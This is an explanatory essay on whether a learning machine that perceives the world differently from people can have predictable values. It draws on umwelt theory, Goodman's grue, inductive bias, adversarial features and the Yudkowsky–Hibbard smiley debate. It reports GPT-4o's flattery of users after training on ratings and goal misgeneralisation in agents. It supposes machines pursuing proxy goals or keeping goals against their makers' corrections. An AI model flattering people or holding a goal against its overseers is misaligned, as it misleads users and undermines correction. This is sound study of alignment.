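# Can We Predict the Values and Behaviour of a Learning Machine That Perceives the World Differently from Us?

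## The question and the ideas behind it

A learning machine, or learner, is a system whose behaviour comes from adjustment to data or reward rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Language models, image classifiers, many game-playing programs and some robots are learners. Their developers choose the data, the design of the network and the score that training raises or lowers. They do not directly choose the finished behaviour, and they discover much of it by trying the machine. The question is whether people who know how a machine learned can predict what it will value and do, given that it perceives the world through inputs unlike those of human eyes and ears, such as lists of numbers standing for pieces of text, grids of pixels or streams of sensor readings.

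Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, list three views of what an AI assistant is. It may be a shallow program that matches inputs to its training data, an alien creature with inscrutable goals, or something like a digital human. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, lean towards the third view, though they grant that it may seem the least intuitive. Anthropic has written that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. It has also written that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know" who the character that users talk to really is. These statements are compatible, because an assistant may closely resemble a person and still surprise its makers.

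The case for expecting surprises starts from the senses, and it borrows an idea from early twentieth-century biology.

### Umwelt

*Umwelt* is the ordinary German word for environment. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-German biologist who studied marine animals, made it a technical term. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he used it for the closed unit formed by an animal's perception world, which is everything the animal perceives, and its effect world, which is everything it brings about.

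The tick is his best-known case. After mating, the eyeless, deaf female climbs to the tip of a twig and hangs there. She lets go when she detects butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off. If she lands on hair, the touch makes her run about until she reaches a warm bare patch, where she bores in. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up and waits again. Of the hundreds of effects that a mammal's body gives off, only these few matter to the tick. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, the older English translation of the book, he also reports experiments in which the tick, once she had pierced an artificial membrane, drank any fluid of the right temperature. Knowing her cues lets us predict her behaviour in both the forest and that laboratory, while assuming that she wants blood works well only in the forest.

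He described the bee's world as somewhat richer. He reported that bees prefer to land on open figures, such as stars and crosses, and avoid closed ones, such as circles and squares. So in a meadow, open blossoms matter to a bee and closed buds do not. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that the bee's eyes respond to ultraviolet light but not to red, so it picks up features of flowers that people cannot see.

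An umwelt is therefore smaller than the physical surroundings. Uexküll described it as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and added that those surroundings, the meadow as the biologist sees it, are just the human umwelt. An observer listing what is in the meadow, like an engineer listing what is in a data set, lists what a human can pick out there.

The word "umwelt" has two meanings, as Feiten (2022) points out in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*. It can mean the set of features that a species' body selects from its environment, which a scientist can study from outside, or the private experience of a single creature, which nobody else can reach. Only the first meaning can be applied to machines without a theory of machine consciousness. Uexküll might well have objected even to that. He wrote against colleagues who took animals for machines, and he thought that anyone who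 held that view should give up hope of glimpsing an umwelt at all. Bosch and colleagues still extend the term to artificial neural networks, arguing that a network's architecture, training data and objective shape what it represents, much as a body and a habitat do for an animal. In this narrower sense, an umwelt is the part of the world that an organism or machine can sense, distinguish and act on.

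### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of numbers, not as letters or sounds. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next in the sequence.

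The parameters start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. Pre-training improves the predictions by making small corrections to the parameters. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of a real document, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss. If the network gave that token a probability of p, the loss is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The gradient descent algorithm then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The software repeats this process over an enormous body of text.

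This procedure doesn't explicitly teach a network about arithmetic or human wishes, but the network must learn something about both to predict text well. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that asks what 347 × 28 is and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs some method of multiplying. To predict stories well, it likewise needs some model of what the characters believe and want.

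Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents and has no special training in answering people. A developer can still make it act as a rough assistant by writing the opening of a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model continue it. One early group put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request to set the tone.

Post-training makes the behaviour developers want more reliable. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good replies and continue the same prediction training on them. Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The network writes its own reply and receives a score from a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The algorithm then makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In symbols, it tries to raise the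 average of R(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the network's own reply, and R is the score. Game-playing programs and robots often learn by the same method, with board positions or camera images in place of text.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it uses both methods on Claude, along with further training on synthetic documents consistent with its principles for the model. All three helped lower the rate of misbehaviour in tests that tempted the model in situations unlike those it was trained on. Marks and colleagues propose a "persona selection model", in which pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and post-training draws out and refines one of them.

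The loss and the score are training signals, and each is only a number. A reply may score 0.9 because it was true, long or flattering to the rater, and the number is the same in each case. Which of these qualities the network learns to repeat depends partly on which differences between replies it can detect.

### What "values" means for a machine

Psychologists often measure human values with questionnaires. The Schwartz framework, for example, scores people on ten values, such as self-direction, by how strongly they agree with statements about what they enjoy and want. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) instead defines AI values as behavioural traits a model can express in its output. It identifies them by having a language model read conversations and name the values in the assistant's replies, which produced everyday labels such as clarity and honesty.

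That is easy to measure but fairly superficial. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values a model expresses shift substantially after minor changes of context, and that these shifts are not random noise. Its framework adapts the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that behaviour is a joint function of the person and the environment. The expressed value is v = C(P, E), where P is the model's prior, E is its environment and C is the cognition that combines them.

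Shifts of this kind do not settle whether a machine has values. A doctor who is blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients may be acting from the same steady concern in both cases. The test is whether a short description of the tendency predicts the shifts, including ones nobody has yet observed. Zare (2026) sets a similar standard in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. She argues that the evidence must show dispositions that stay stable under disturbance, in unfamiliar situations and when incentives change, and that outputs an evaluator approves of are not enough.

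Here, a machine's values are the stable tendencies that explain which outcomes or actions it favours across situations. This definition applies whether or not the machine has feelings. Zare sets further conditions for character, including bodily regulation and a continuous history, but a forecaster does not need those conditions to be met.

The definition also separates a network's values from what its developer wanted. The values are the tendencies the network has after training, which may differ from both the developer's stated hopes and the score used in training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character it hopes Claude will have and concedes that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise".

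### Four ways of being alien

People who call AI alien may mean that it differs from us in its inputs, its concepts, its motives, or how it extends what it learned to new cases. It helps to distinguish these meanings because people can switch from one to another in an argument without noticing.

Systems that receive different inputs can still share concepts. A concept here is an internal state that sorts cases into kinds and that the system reuses across many situations. Bosch and colleagues observe that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers deliver very different information, yet all of them can reveal a solid object in the way. A bat and a cat may therefore share something like the concept of an obstacle.

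Two learners can receive the same input and still apply different concepts to it. When a person and an image classifier see the same photograph, the person relies more on overall shape, while most conventionally trained classifiers rely more on surface texture. Such a difference can stay hidden for a long time. Darwin saw that earthworms drag leaves and pine needles into their burrows by different ends, gripping each at the end that slides in easily, and biologists concluded that worms perceive shape. Later experimenters gave worms small sticks of uniform shape, and the worms took hold of either end. When the experimenters dusted one end with powder from the tip of a cherry leaf and the other with powder from the stem, the worms could tell the ends apart, because they had been going by taste.

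Two agents can have the same inputs and concepts but different motives. A swindler and a social worker may understand a lonely pensioner equally well but have different aims. An animal's response to the same object can also change with its needs. A hermit crab that has lost the anemones from its shell will plant a new one there, a crab without a shell will try to crawl inside the anemone, and a starving crab will eat it.

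A learner may also extend what it was taught to new cases in ways we would not. Experimenters taught a dog to jump onto a chair at the word "chair", then removed the chair and repeated the command. The dog jumped onto boxes, shelves and overturned footstools, all things a dog can sit on. It did so because its concept of a chair differed from ours, but a learner that shares our concepts can also generalise differently. Suppose that every parcel a sorting machine learned to send left was both red and heavy. Even if the machine has exactly our concepts of red and heavy, it may send a light red parcel left because of its colour, when its owner meant it to sort by weight.

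A model reads tokens, which shows that its inputs are alien. To show that its concepts, motives or way of generalising are also alien, we would need separate evidence for each.

### The argument as a chain

The argument for expecting surprises connects these senses in a particular order:

1. A machine with different senses forms different concepts.
2. Because its concepts differ, the same training signal gives it different values from those it would give a human learner.
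3. People predict others by intuition, which assumes human concepts and human values, so they mispredict what such a machine will do.

An imagined warehouse robot shows how the steps fit together. It finds objects only by reading the radio tags on the stock, and supervisors give it a high score whenever the floor looks tidy. Its umwelt contains only tagged things, so it doesn't form the human concept of clutter. During training, it learns to associate high scores with floors without tags. When somebody later drops an untagged coat in the aisle, the robot leaves it there, which surprises people who thought it valued tidiness.

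Learners with different senses can still form the same concepts if their senses carry the same structure and learning recovers it, as may happen with the bat and the cat. A machine that learns from human writing could also pick up human concepts, because people have already put their own distinctions into the text.

Whether a machine's different concepts lead to different values depends on which concepts differ. A machine might sort birdsong in a way no ornithologist would recognise and still have an ordinary grasp of honesty. Or it might have the human concept of honesty alongside stranger ones, and its values would then depend on which of them training strengthens. The forum essay *The AI is the model* explains why different concepts could lead to different values. Suppose a machine predicts the world best in terms of atoms, its "native ontology". A man's wish to go to the gym is not a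 particular arrangement of atoms, and a system can make sense of it only if it also has usable concepts of the man, of going and of a gym. If the machine lacks those concepts, training can attach value only to some stand-in.

The step from odd values to wrong predictions assumes that people can rely only on intuition. The biologists who knew the tick's cues did not have to imagine being a tick to predict what it would do. Someone who knows a machine's inputs, training and test record might likewise predict its behaviour well, even if they find its aims bizarre. The step also fails if the odd values and the expected ones lead to the same actions in every situation the machine will encounter.

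The argument needs all three steps, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 50% chance. But the failure of a step would not make machines predictable. The swindler can have unwelcome motives without unusual senses, and the parcel sorter goes wrong even with human concepts.

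## Why the same data can teach different lessons

Nothing in the parcel sorter's training showed whether its owner cared about colour or weight. Another thousand red, heavy parcels would not have helped, because each would have fitted both rules. Every learner that generalises beyond its examples, including a person, faces this problem, and something other than the data has to resolve it.

### Grue

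In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known demonstration that the same data can support different predictions. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gem specialist examines many emeralds before some time t and finds them all green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald the specialist has examined is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as strongly as "all emeralds are green", yet the grue rule predicts that the next emerald, first examined after t, will be blue. We can define endlessly many words like "grue", each with its own prediction.

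We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. Goodman showed this with a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen". The definitions in the two languages have the same form, so no rule about the form of words can separate the sensible categories from the silly ones.

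Goodman's solution was that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words for the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes a human habit but doesn't show that the habit is correct, and a newly built machine has no such history. A forum essay, *The New Riddle of Induction*, argues instead that a neutral perspective on colour exists, although an agent can never be certain that its own perspective is neutral. Detectors give this view some support, because one for green needs only a light filter, while one for grue also needs a clock. Physical senses can therefore make one category easier to detect than another, even when logic gives no reason to prefer either.

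### Innate similarity

W. V. Quine observed in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The animal must already treat some things as more alike than others. Without such a "prior spacing of qualities", no creature could form a habit, because every new thing would resemble the old one equally.

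We can picture this spacing as a map on which a lesson learned at one point spreads to nearby points. Creatures with different maps learn different lessons from the same reward. Bees cannot see red, so they presumably place a red circle near a dark one. Quine thought that natural selection had shaped the human map to fit nature's regularities well enough for everyday predictions, and that science later redraws it.

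In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that babies have built-in prejudices about which similarities matter. They learn colour words late despite their parents' efforts, which suggested to him that colour is not among the similarities they care about most. He proposed to avoid the philosophical problem by giving a robot similar prejudices. It would form its hypotheses in a restricted language that could not express many of the awkward ones.

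McCarthy's restricted language and Quine's spacing are both forms of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. A neural network's bias comes from its design, its starting parameters, its update rule and any earlier training. Engineers choose most of these, but they rarely have a clear idea of the map that will result.

### No free lunch

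Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000 and is involved in both disputes described below. His *Magical Categories* (2008) uses a count to show how much a learner depends on its bias. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A yes-or-no concept divides those images into two groups, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no bias could identify the right one only after seeing a label for every possible image.

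David Wolpert proved a more general result in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose, for example, that objects differ in three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds of object. A teacher gives five of them one of two labels and leaves the learner to guess the rest. There are eight ways to label the remaining three (2 × 2 × 2). If all eight are equally likely, any guess about one of these objects is right in four of the labellings and wrong in the other four. Every method of learning is therefore right half the time on average for the unlabelled objects, even a method that predicts the opposite of what past experience suggests.

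The theorem assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely and that the score counts only cases outside the training data. The first assumption is false in the real world. Most possible labellings have no pattern, but real categories such as "edible" or "grammatical" do, and learners exploit those patterns. So the theorem shows that a learner beats chance on new cases only if its bias suits the world, but not that learning is hopeless or that all methods do equally well in practice.

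This also limits how different from us a successful learner can be. If a machine and a person both do well across a wide range of new tasks, both must have biases that suit those tasks. They can still differ on cases that the tasks never test.

### Bayes' rule and the price of a hypothesis

Bayes' rule makes the role of bias exact. Let h be a hypothesis and D the data. Then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

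Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in, and P(D | h) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. When we compare two hypotheses, P(D) cancels:

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both hypotheses predicted the data equally well, the ratio in the first pair of brackets is 1 and their relative probabilities don't change. A gem specialist who starts out thinking "green" is a thousand times more likely than "grue" will still think so after seeing a million emeralds. Ordinary networks don't carry out this calculation, but their design makes some generalisations easier to reach than others, which has much the same effect as a prior.

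A common way to set priors is to favour simple hypotheses, for instance by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A rule ten bits longer than its rival then starts out 1,024 times less likely. However, the length of a rule depends on the language, as Goodman's two speakers show. A standard theorem about description length limits this effect: switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of a hypothesis's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Evidence that favours one hypothesis over another will eventually outweigh that difference, but no amount of evidence will do so if both hypotheses fit it equally well.

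The way a sensor encodes its input has the same effect as a choice of language. Suppose two machines sort parcels by size. One measures width and height, while the other measures the area of the front and the ratio of width to height. Each could calculate the other's measurements from its own, so they have the same information. Both learn from square parcels, with those 5 cm wide going left and those 20 cm wide going right. A simple rule for the first machine is "right if wider than 10 cm", and a simple rule for the second is "right if larger than 100 square cm". These rules agree on every square parcel, but they disagree on a parcel 30 cm wide and 2 cm high. The first machine sends it right because it is wider than 10 cm, while the second sends it left because its area is only 60 square cm.

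Changing a machine's senses can change which rules it is able to consider, as well as how long those rules are. Without a colour sensor, a machine cannot consider any rule about colour. In Bayesian terms, such a rule has a prior of zero, which no amount of data can raise. A sensor that people lack lets the machine consider rules that its owners would never think to exclude.

### A feature that people cannot see

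Suppose a fruit-grading machine learns to pick ripe fruit. Feature A is a red skin, which people can see. Feature B is a bright reflection in infrared light, which only the machine can detect. In training, every fruit labelled "yes" has both features, and every fruit labelled "no" has neither. The machine has four candidate rules.

| Rule | Prior | Fruit with A only | Fruit with B only | After one fruit with A only, labelled yes |
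|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | yes | no | 0.57 |
| B | 0.50 | no | yes | 0 |
| A and B | 0.15 | no | no | 0 |
| A or B | 0.15 | yes | yes | 0.43 |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, so their probabilities after training are the same as before it. Now a red fruit arrives without the infrared reflection. Only "A" and "A or B" say yes to it, so the machine says yes with probability 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. That figure is the same after ten training examples or ten million. (This assumes that the machine answers in proportion to its probabilities. If it always gave the likelier answer, it would say no every time.)

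The machine's owner, who cannot see B, never considers the other three rules and confidently expects a yes. An engineer who knew about the infrared sensor and the machine's prior would have predicted 0.35. The owner is surprised because they don't know the machine's bias. They could learn it in this toy case, but a real network's bias is harder to learn because nobody can simply look up its prior.

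If a teacher labels the red fruit "yes", that rules out "B" and "A and B". Rescaling the remaining probabilities, 0.20 and 0.15, so that they add up to 1 raises "A" to 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. A second example, with B but not A and labelled "no", would leave only "A". People who can't see B can't choose such examples deliberately, but they could gather fruit from many orchards and hope that some of it has one feature without the other. The machine's uncertainty depends on A and B *always* coinciding. A large, varied data set will often contain some exceptions, and in this example two would be enough. A network may need many more, since it can fit a few exceptions as special cases and keep its favoured rule for everything else.

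Goodman found a similar problem in the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had tried to reconstruct qualities such as colours using only the resemblances between moments of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Carnap's procedure works on some sets of coloured bars, but if green never appears on a bar without black, the procedure recovers black and red and misses green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship" difficulty.

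### The detached lever

Children face a similar problem. Parents punish the thefts they discover, which fits both "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". If anything, the evidence favours the second rule, since children keep what they steal when nobody notices. Yet most children grow up with some aversion to theft itself.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* argues that children inherit most of what makes a kind upbringing work. The title comes from a half-remembered science-fiction programme in which a ship's captain boards an alien vessel that can pass through asteroids, takes the lever that controls this power, and carries it back to his own ship, where it somehow still works. Yudkowsky argues that a kind upbringing is like the lever. We credit it with the result because it is visible and varies from family to family, and we overlook the machinery it operates in the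 child's brain because that is hidden and much the same in everyone.

His main analogy is an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the coat, but the animal's genes make that response possible. Growing a coat only in the cold takes more genetic machinery than always growing one, because the animal also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to the coat. A species without this machinery would not grow a thick coat in the cold. By the same reasoning, a machine built to maximise paperclips would still do so even if loving parents raised it.

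Yudkowsky supports this with human cases. Children who hear only a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole with a full grammar, so they must add something their surroundings lack. Linguists still argue about how much of what they add is innate. He also cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless citizens, but this is weaker evidence because Soviet childhoods differed from the ideal in many other ways.

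In a later chatroom dialogue with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, offered a rival explanation of the honest child. Five-year-olds are bad at stealing, so they get caught even when they expect not to. The brain tries both "steal when you won't get caught" and "never steal", finds that the second works better, and never checks again. On this account the child needs no moral instinct, and a machine could learn honesty in the same way.

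Yudkowsky replied that experimental psychology points to built-in machinery, since people do better at the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, when it involves catching cheats than when it involves letters and numbers. He granted that Alexander's mechanism could work for an arbitrary rule. A child who learns never to press a red button might never discover that pressing it is safe if they also press the blue one. This concession is significant because it allows ordinary learning to produce a rule stricter than the training signal requires. But the mechanism only works if the learner stops exploring, and a machine that practises over millions of trials is more likely than a child to find the exception.

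Alexander then asked whether engineers could get an artificial network to learn "don't steal" too by giving it the brain's structure and the same experience. Yudkowsky said no, because brains and artificial networks are produced so differently. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the remainder concerns the brain's wiring, that leaves about 7.5 megabytes, which evolution refined over an enormous number of generations. The child then learns from experience by other methods. Present-day networks have no equivalent of this compact genetic information, and gradient descent directly adjusts their far larger set of parameters. Alexander agreed that he had conflated evolution's learning with childhood's. Yudkowsky's answer concerns what current methods would build, so it does not show that a machine with truly the same structure and experience would turn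 out differently.

He also described a case in which strange machinery would do little harm. If a program plays a game under exactly the conditions it trained in, and the score captures everything its makers want, training will remove the faults that matter.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that a machine would show resentment, or any other human emotional response, only if programmers deliberately wrote it in. Nobody wrote resentment into language models, yet they can play resentful or kind characters convincingly because they learned to predict what people write. Anthropic's training on synthetic documents showed that something like an upbringing also works on them. Yudkowsky's central claim, that an upbringing's effect depends on what the learner starts with, still holds. The documents would do little for a network with random parameters, and they work on Claude because pre-training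 has already built something for them to act on. But Yudkowsky was wrong to think that only deliberate design could build it.

### The smiling faces

The other dispute began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard thought a clever enough machine would find loopholes in fixed laws for robots, so he wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy. He warned against reducing those values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might then be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people.

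In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He suggested that a network trained on smiling faces might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. A superintelligent machine whose values were defined by that network might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an old story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classifies 100 new photographs perfectly. The Pentagon tries it and finds it no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. He later wrote that he had never traced the story to its source and that it might not be true.

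The two men argued on public mailing lists that June, in a thread titled *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed to use networks like the Army's. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, it would recognise human expressions better than we do, and smileys would not fool it. He had also revised the plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky answered that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs. He also argued that the machine would not read over its code and reject the bad parts, because "The AI *is* the code." Since it could not make molecular smileys during training, he said, nobody would have occasion to correct it about them.

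Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, and asked him to test the idea against a machine that recognised emotions as accurately as any person. Yudkowsky replied that any computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but it needs information that is not in the pictures to sort them as we wish. If the Army had wanted a weather detector, it could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have seemed stupid.

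Hibbard accepted that the issue was how the machine would classify things, but argued that people largely agree on how to do this. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for matching human classifications would learn that consensus, which clearly holds that a molecular smiley is not a human being. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley from a face.

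In the fruit grader example, Yudkowsky was right that making the machine bigger or cleverer doesn't help if the examples don't separate the rules. But Hibbard's revised plan would keep supplying examples that do. The plan works only if people can label each new kind of case before the machine acts on it, and if the machine can't manufacture their agreement. *Magical Categories* warns that a machine rewarded for human approval might mass-produce things that merely resemble a programmer saying yes.

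Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on that essay that a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people, because intelligence requires reliable abstractions. He added that it could still cover the world with smiling faces if that was its goal. Yudkowsky himself described how even a machine with Hibbard's exact concept of a smile might wire human faces into permanent grins. Hibbard eventually conceded a similar point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and that this "true error" made the argument about smileys moot.

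Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defended and extended Hibbard's original complaint. He argued that scenarios in which a machine plans to drug everyone into bliss assume a logic-based machine that treats its own conclusions as beyond question. But a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so if its programmers told it that such a plan resulted from a design error, it would have to take them seriously. Loosemore thought intelligence was more likely to come from systems that balance many weak constraints at once, as brains do. He expected even a badly designed logical machine to notice its contradiction and rebuild itself as that kind of system.

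The weak point is the step from doubting one's conclusions to doubting one's goals. A machine may accept that its design was a mistake by its makers' standards and still pursue its goal, unless that goal already includes meeting those standards. A person can likewise learn that evolution favours having many children and still not want any.

Later systems support Hibbard on recognition. Current models that handle text and images can tell a smiley sticker from a happy person and explain why a galaxy of stickers would make nobody happy. They learned this mostly from material people produced, which is roughly the consensus he had in mind. They also resemble Loosemore's weak-constraint systems more than his logical machine.

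Evidence also supports Yudkowsky's concern about unintended rules. Besides the image classifiers that go by texture, some game-playing agents have pursued the wrong one of two goals that coincided in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that classifiers would label with high confidence. Many of the images they found looked to people like static or abstract patterns, a result similar to the molecular smiley on a small scale.

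There is also some evidence for Legg's distinction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI attributed the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models of that generation could already explain the difference between flattery and help, but the updated model flattered people anyway. Loosemore's theory would suggest that the model should have corrected itself, and it did not, although it was far from the superintelligence he had in mind.

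## What current models perceive

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. A person who looks at the same photograph on a screen gets nearly the same information. So when the person and the classifier label the photograph differently, it is usually because they have learned to use different parts of that information.

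### Shape and texture

The best-known difference is texture bias. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People name the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, favours the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Most such classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, where a patch of fur or scales is often enough to identify the object. Shape and texture usually indicate the same label in these photographs, so which one a network relies on depends on its inductive bias.

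Later work has made the size of this gap less certain. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) checked how consistently people could identify the cues in the original pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the textures scored 0.29 and the shapes 0.73. Some people may therefore have named the shape because they couldn't make out the texture. *Visual Anagrams* found a problem with the networks' scores too, since erasing the texture around the object is enough to raise a network's shape score.

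In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time, which avoided such conflicts. They found that convolutional networks, the older standard design, rely mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour. Newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

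Changes in training can bring models' perception closer to people's. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained in a way that imitated how an infant's sight develops. One classified images by shape 83% of the time, compared with 88% for children aged four to six, but lost about four percentage points of accuracy. In October 2026, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reported that standard networks still favoured texture and that guidance from language moved them towards shape. Language may have this effect because everyday nouns tend to group objects by shape. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) notes that children rely on shape from early on when they learn what a new word refers to.

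### Features that people cannot see

Adversarial examples show a more surprising difference. An attacker takes a photograph that a network classifies correctly and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the network's answer. The attacker then changes many pixels slightly, each in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. The network may now confidently label an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant, perhaps with a little noise.

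*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks make these errors because they use real patterns in the photographs that people don't notice. Many researchers had taken the errors for quirks of the networks. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, adjusted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful but non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

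To show that such features exist, they built a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class at random. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly until the classifier gave the target as its answer.
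4. They replaced the true label with the target, so that the picture, which still looked like a dog, now had the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

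A second, harder version of the test used a fixed rule for the targets, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network could learn this set from visible features, by learning that things that look like dogs are called cats, but it would then get ordinary photographs wrong. The hidden features predicted the correct answer on those photographs, and the network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. So it had learned a good deal from the hidden features, even though visible ones would have worked equally well in training.

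This is a real example of the fruit grader's feature B, except that the machine has no extra sensor. People see the same pixels, but human vision makes little use of the pattern in them. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the photographs to keep only the features used by a network that had been trained on images altered to fool it. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt photographs was much harder to fool.

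The hidden features also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second mislabelled set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. They argued that, for a network, a non-robust feature is as valid a basis for classification as a tail or an ear, and that adversarial examples seem strange because of human ideas about which images are alike.

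Later papers have narrowed this conclusion. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, recognisable parts of things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a real feature should also help networks trained in ways other than sorting labelled pictures, and concludes that non-robust features do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs. Their experiment still shows that networks can learn predictive patterns their trainers would not think to look for.

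People can perceive these patterns to some extent. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often guess which label a machine had given to a fooling image. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement between people and machines was weak, came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and fell almost to chance under better controls.

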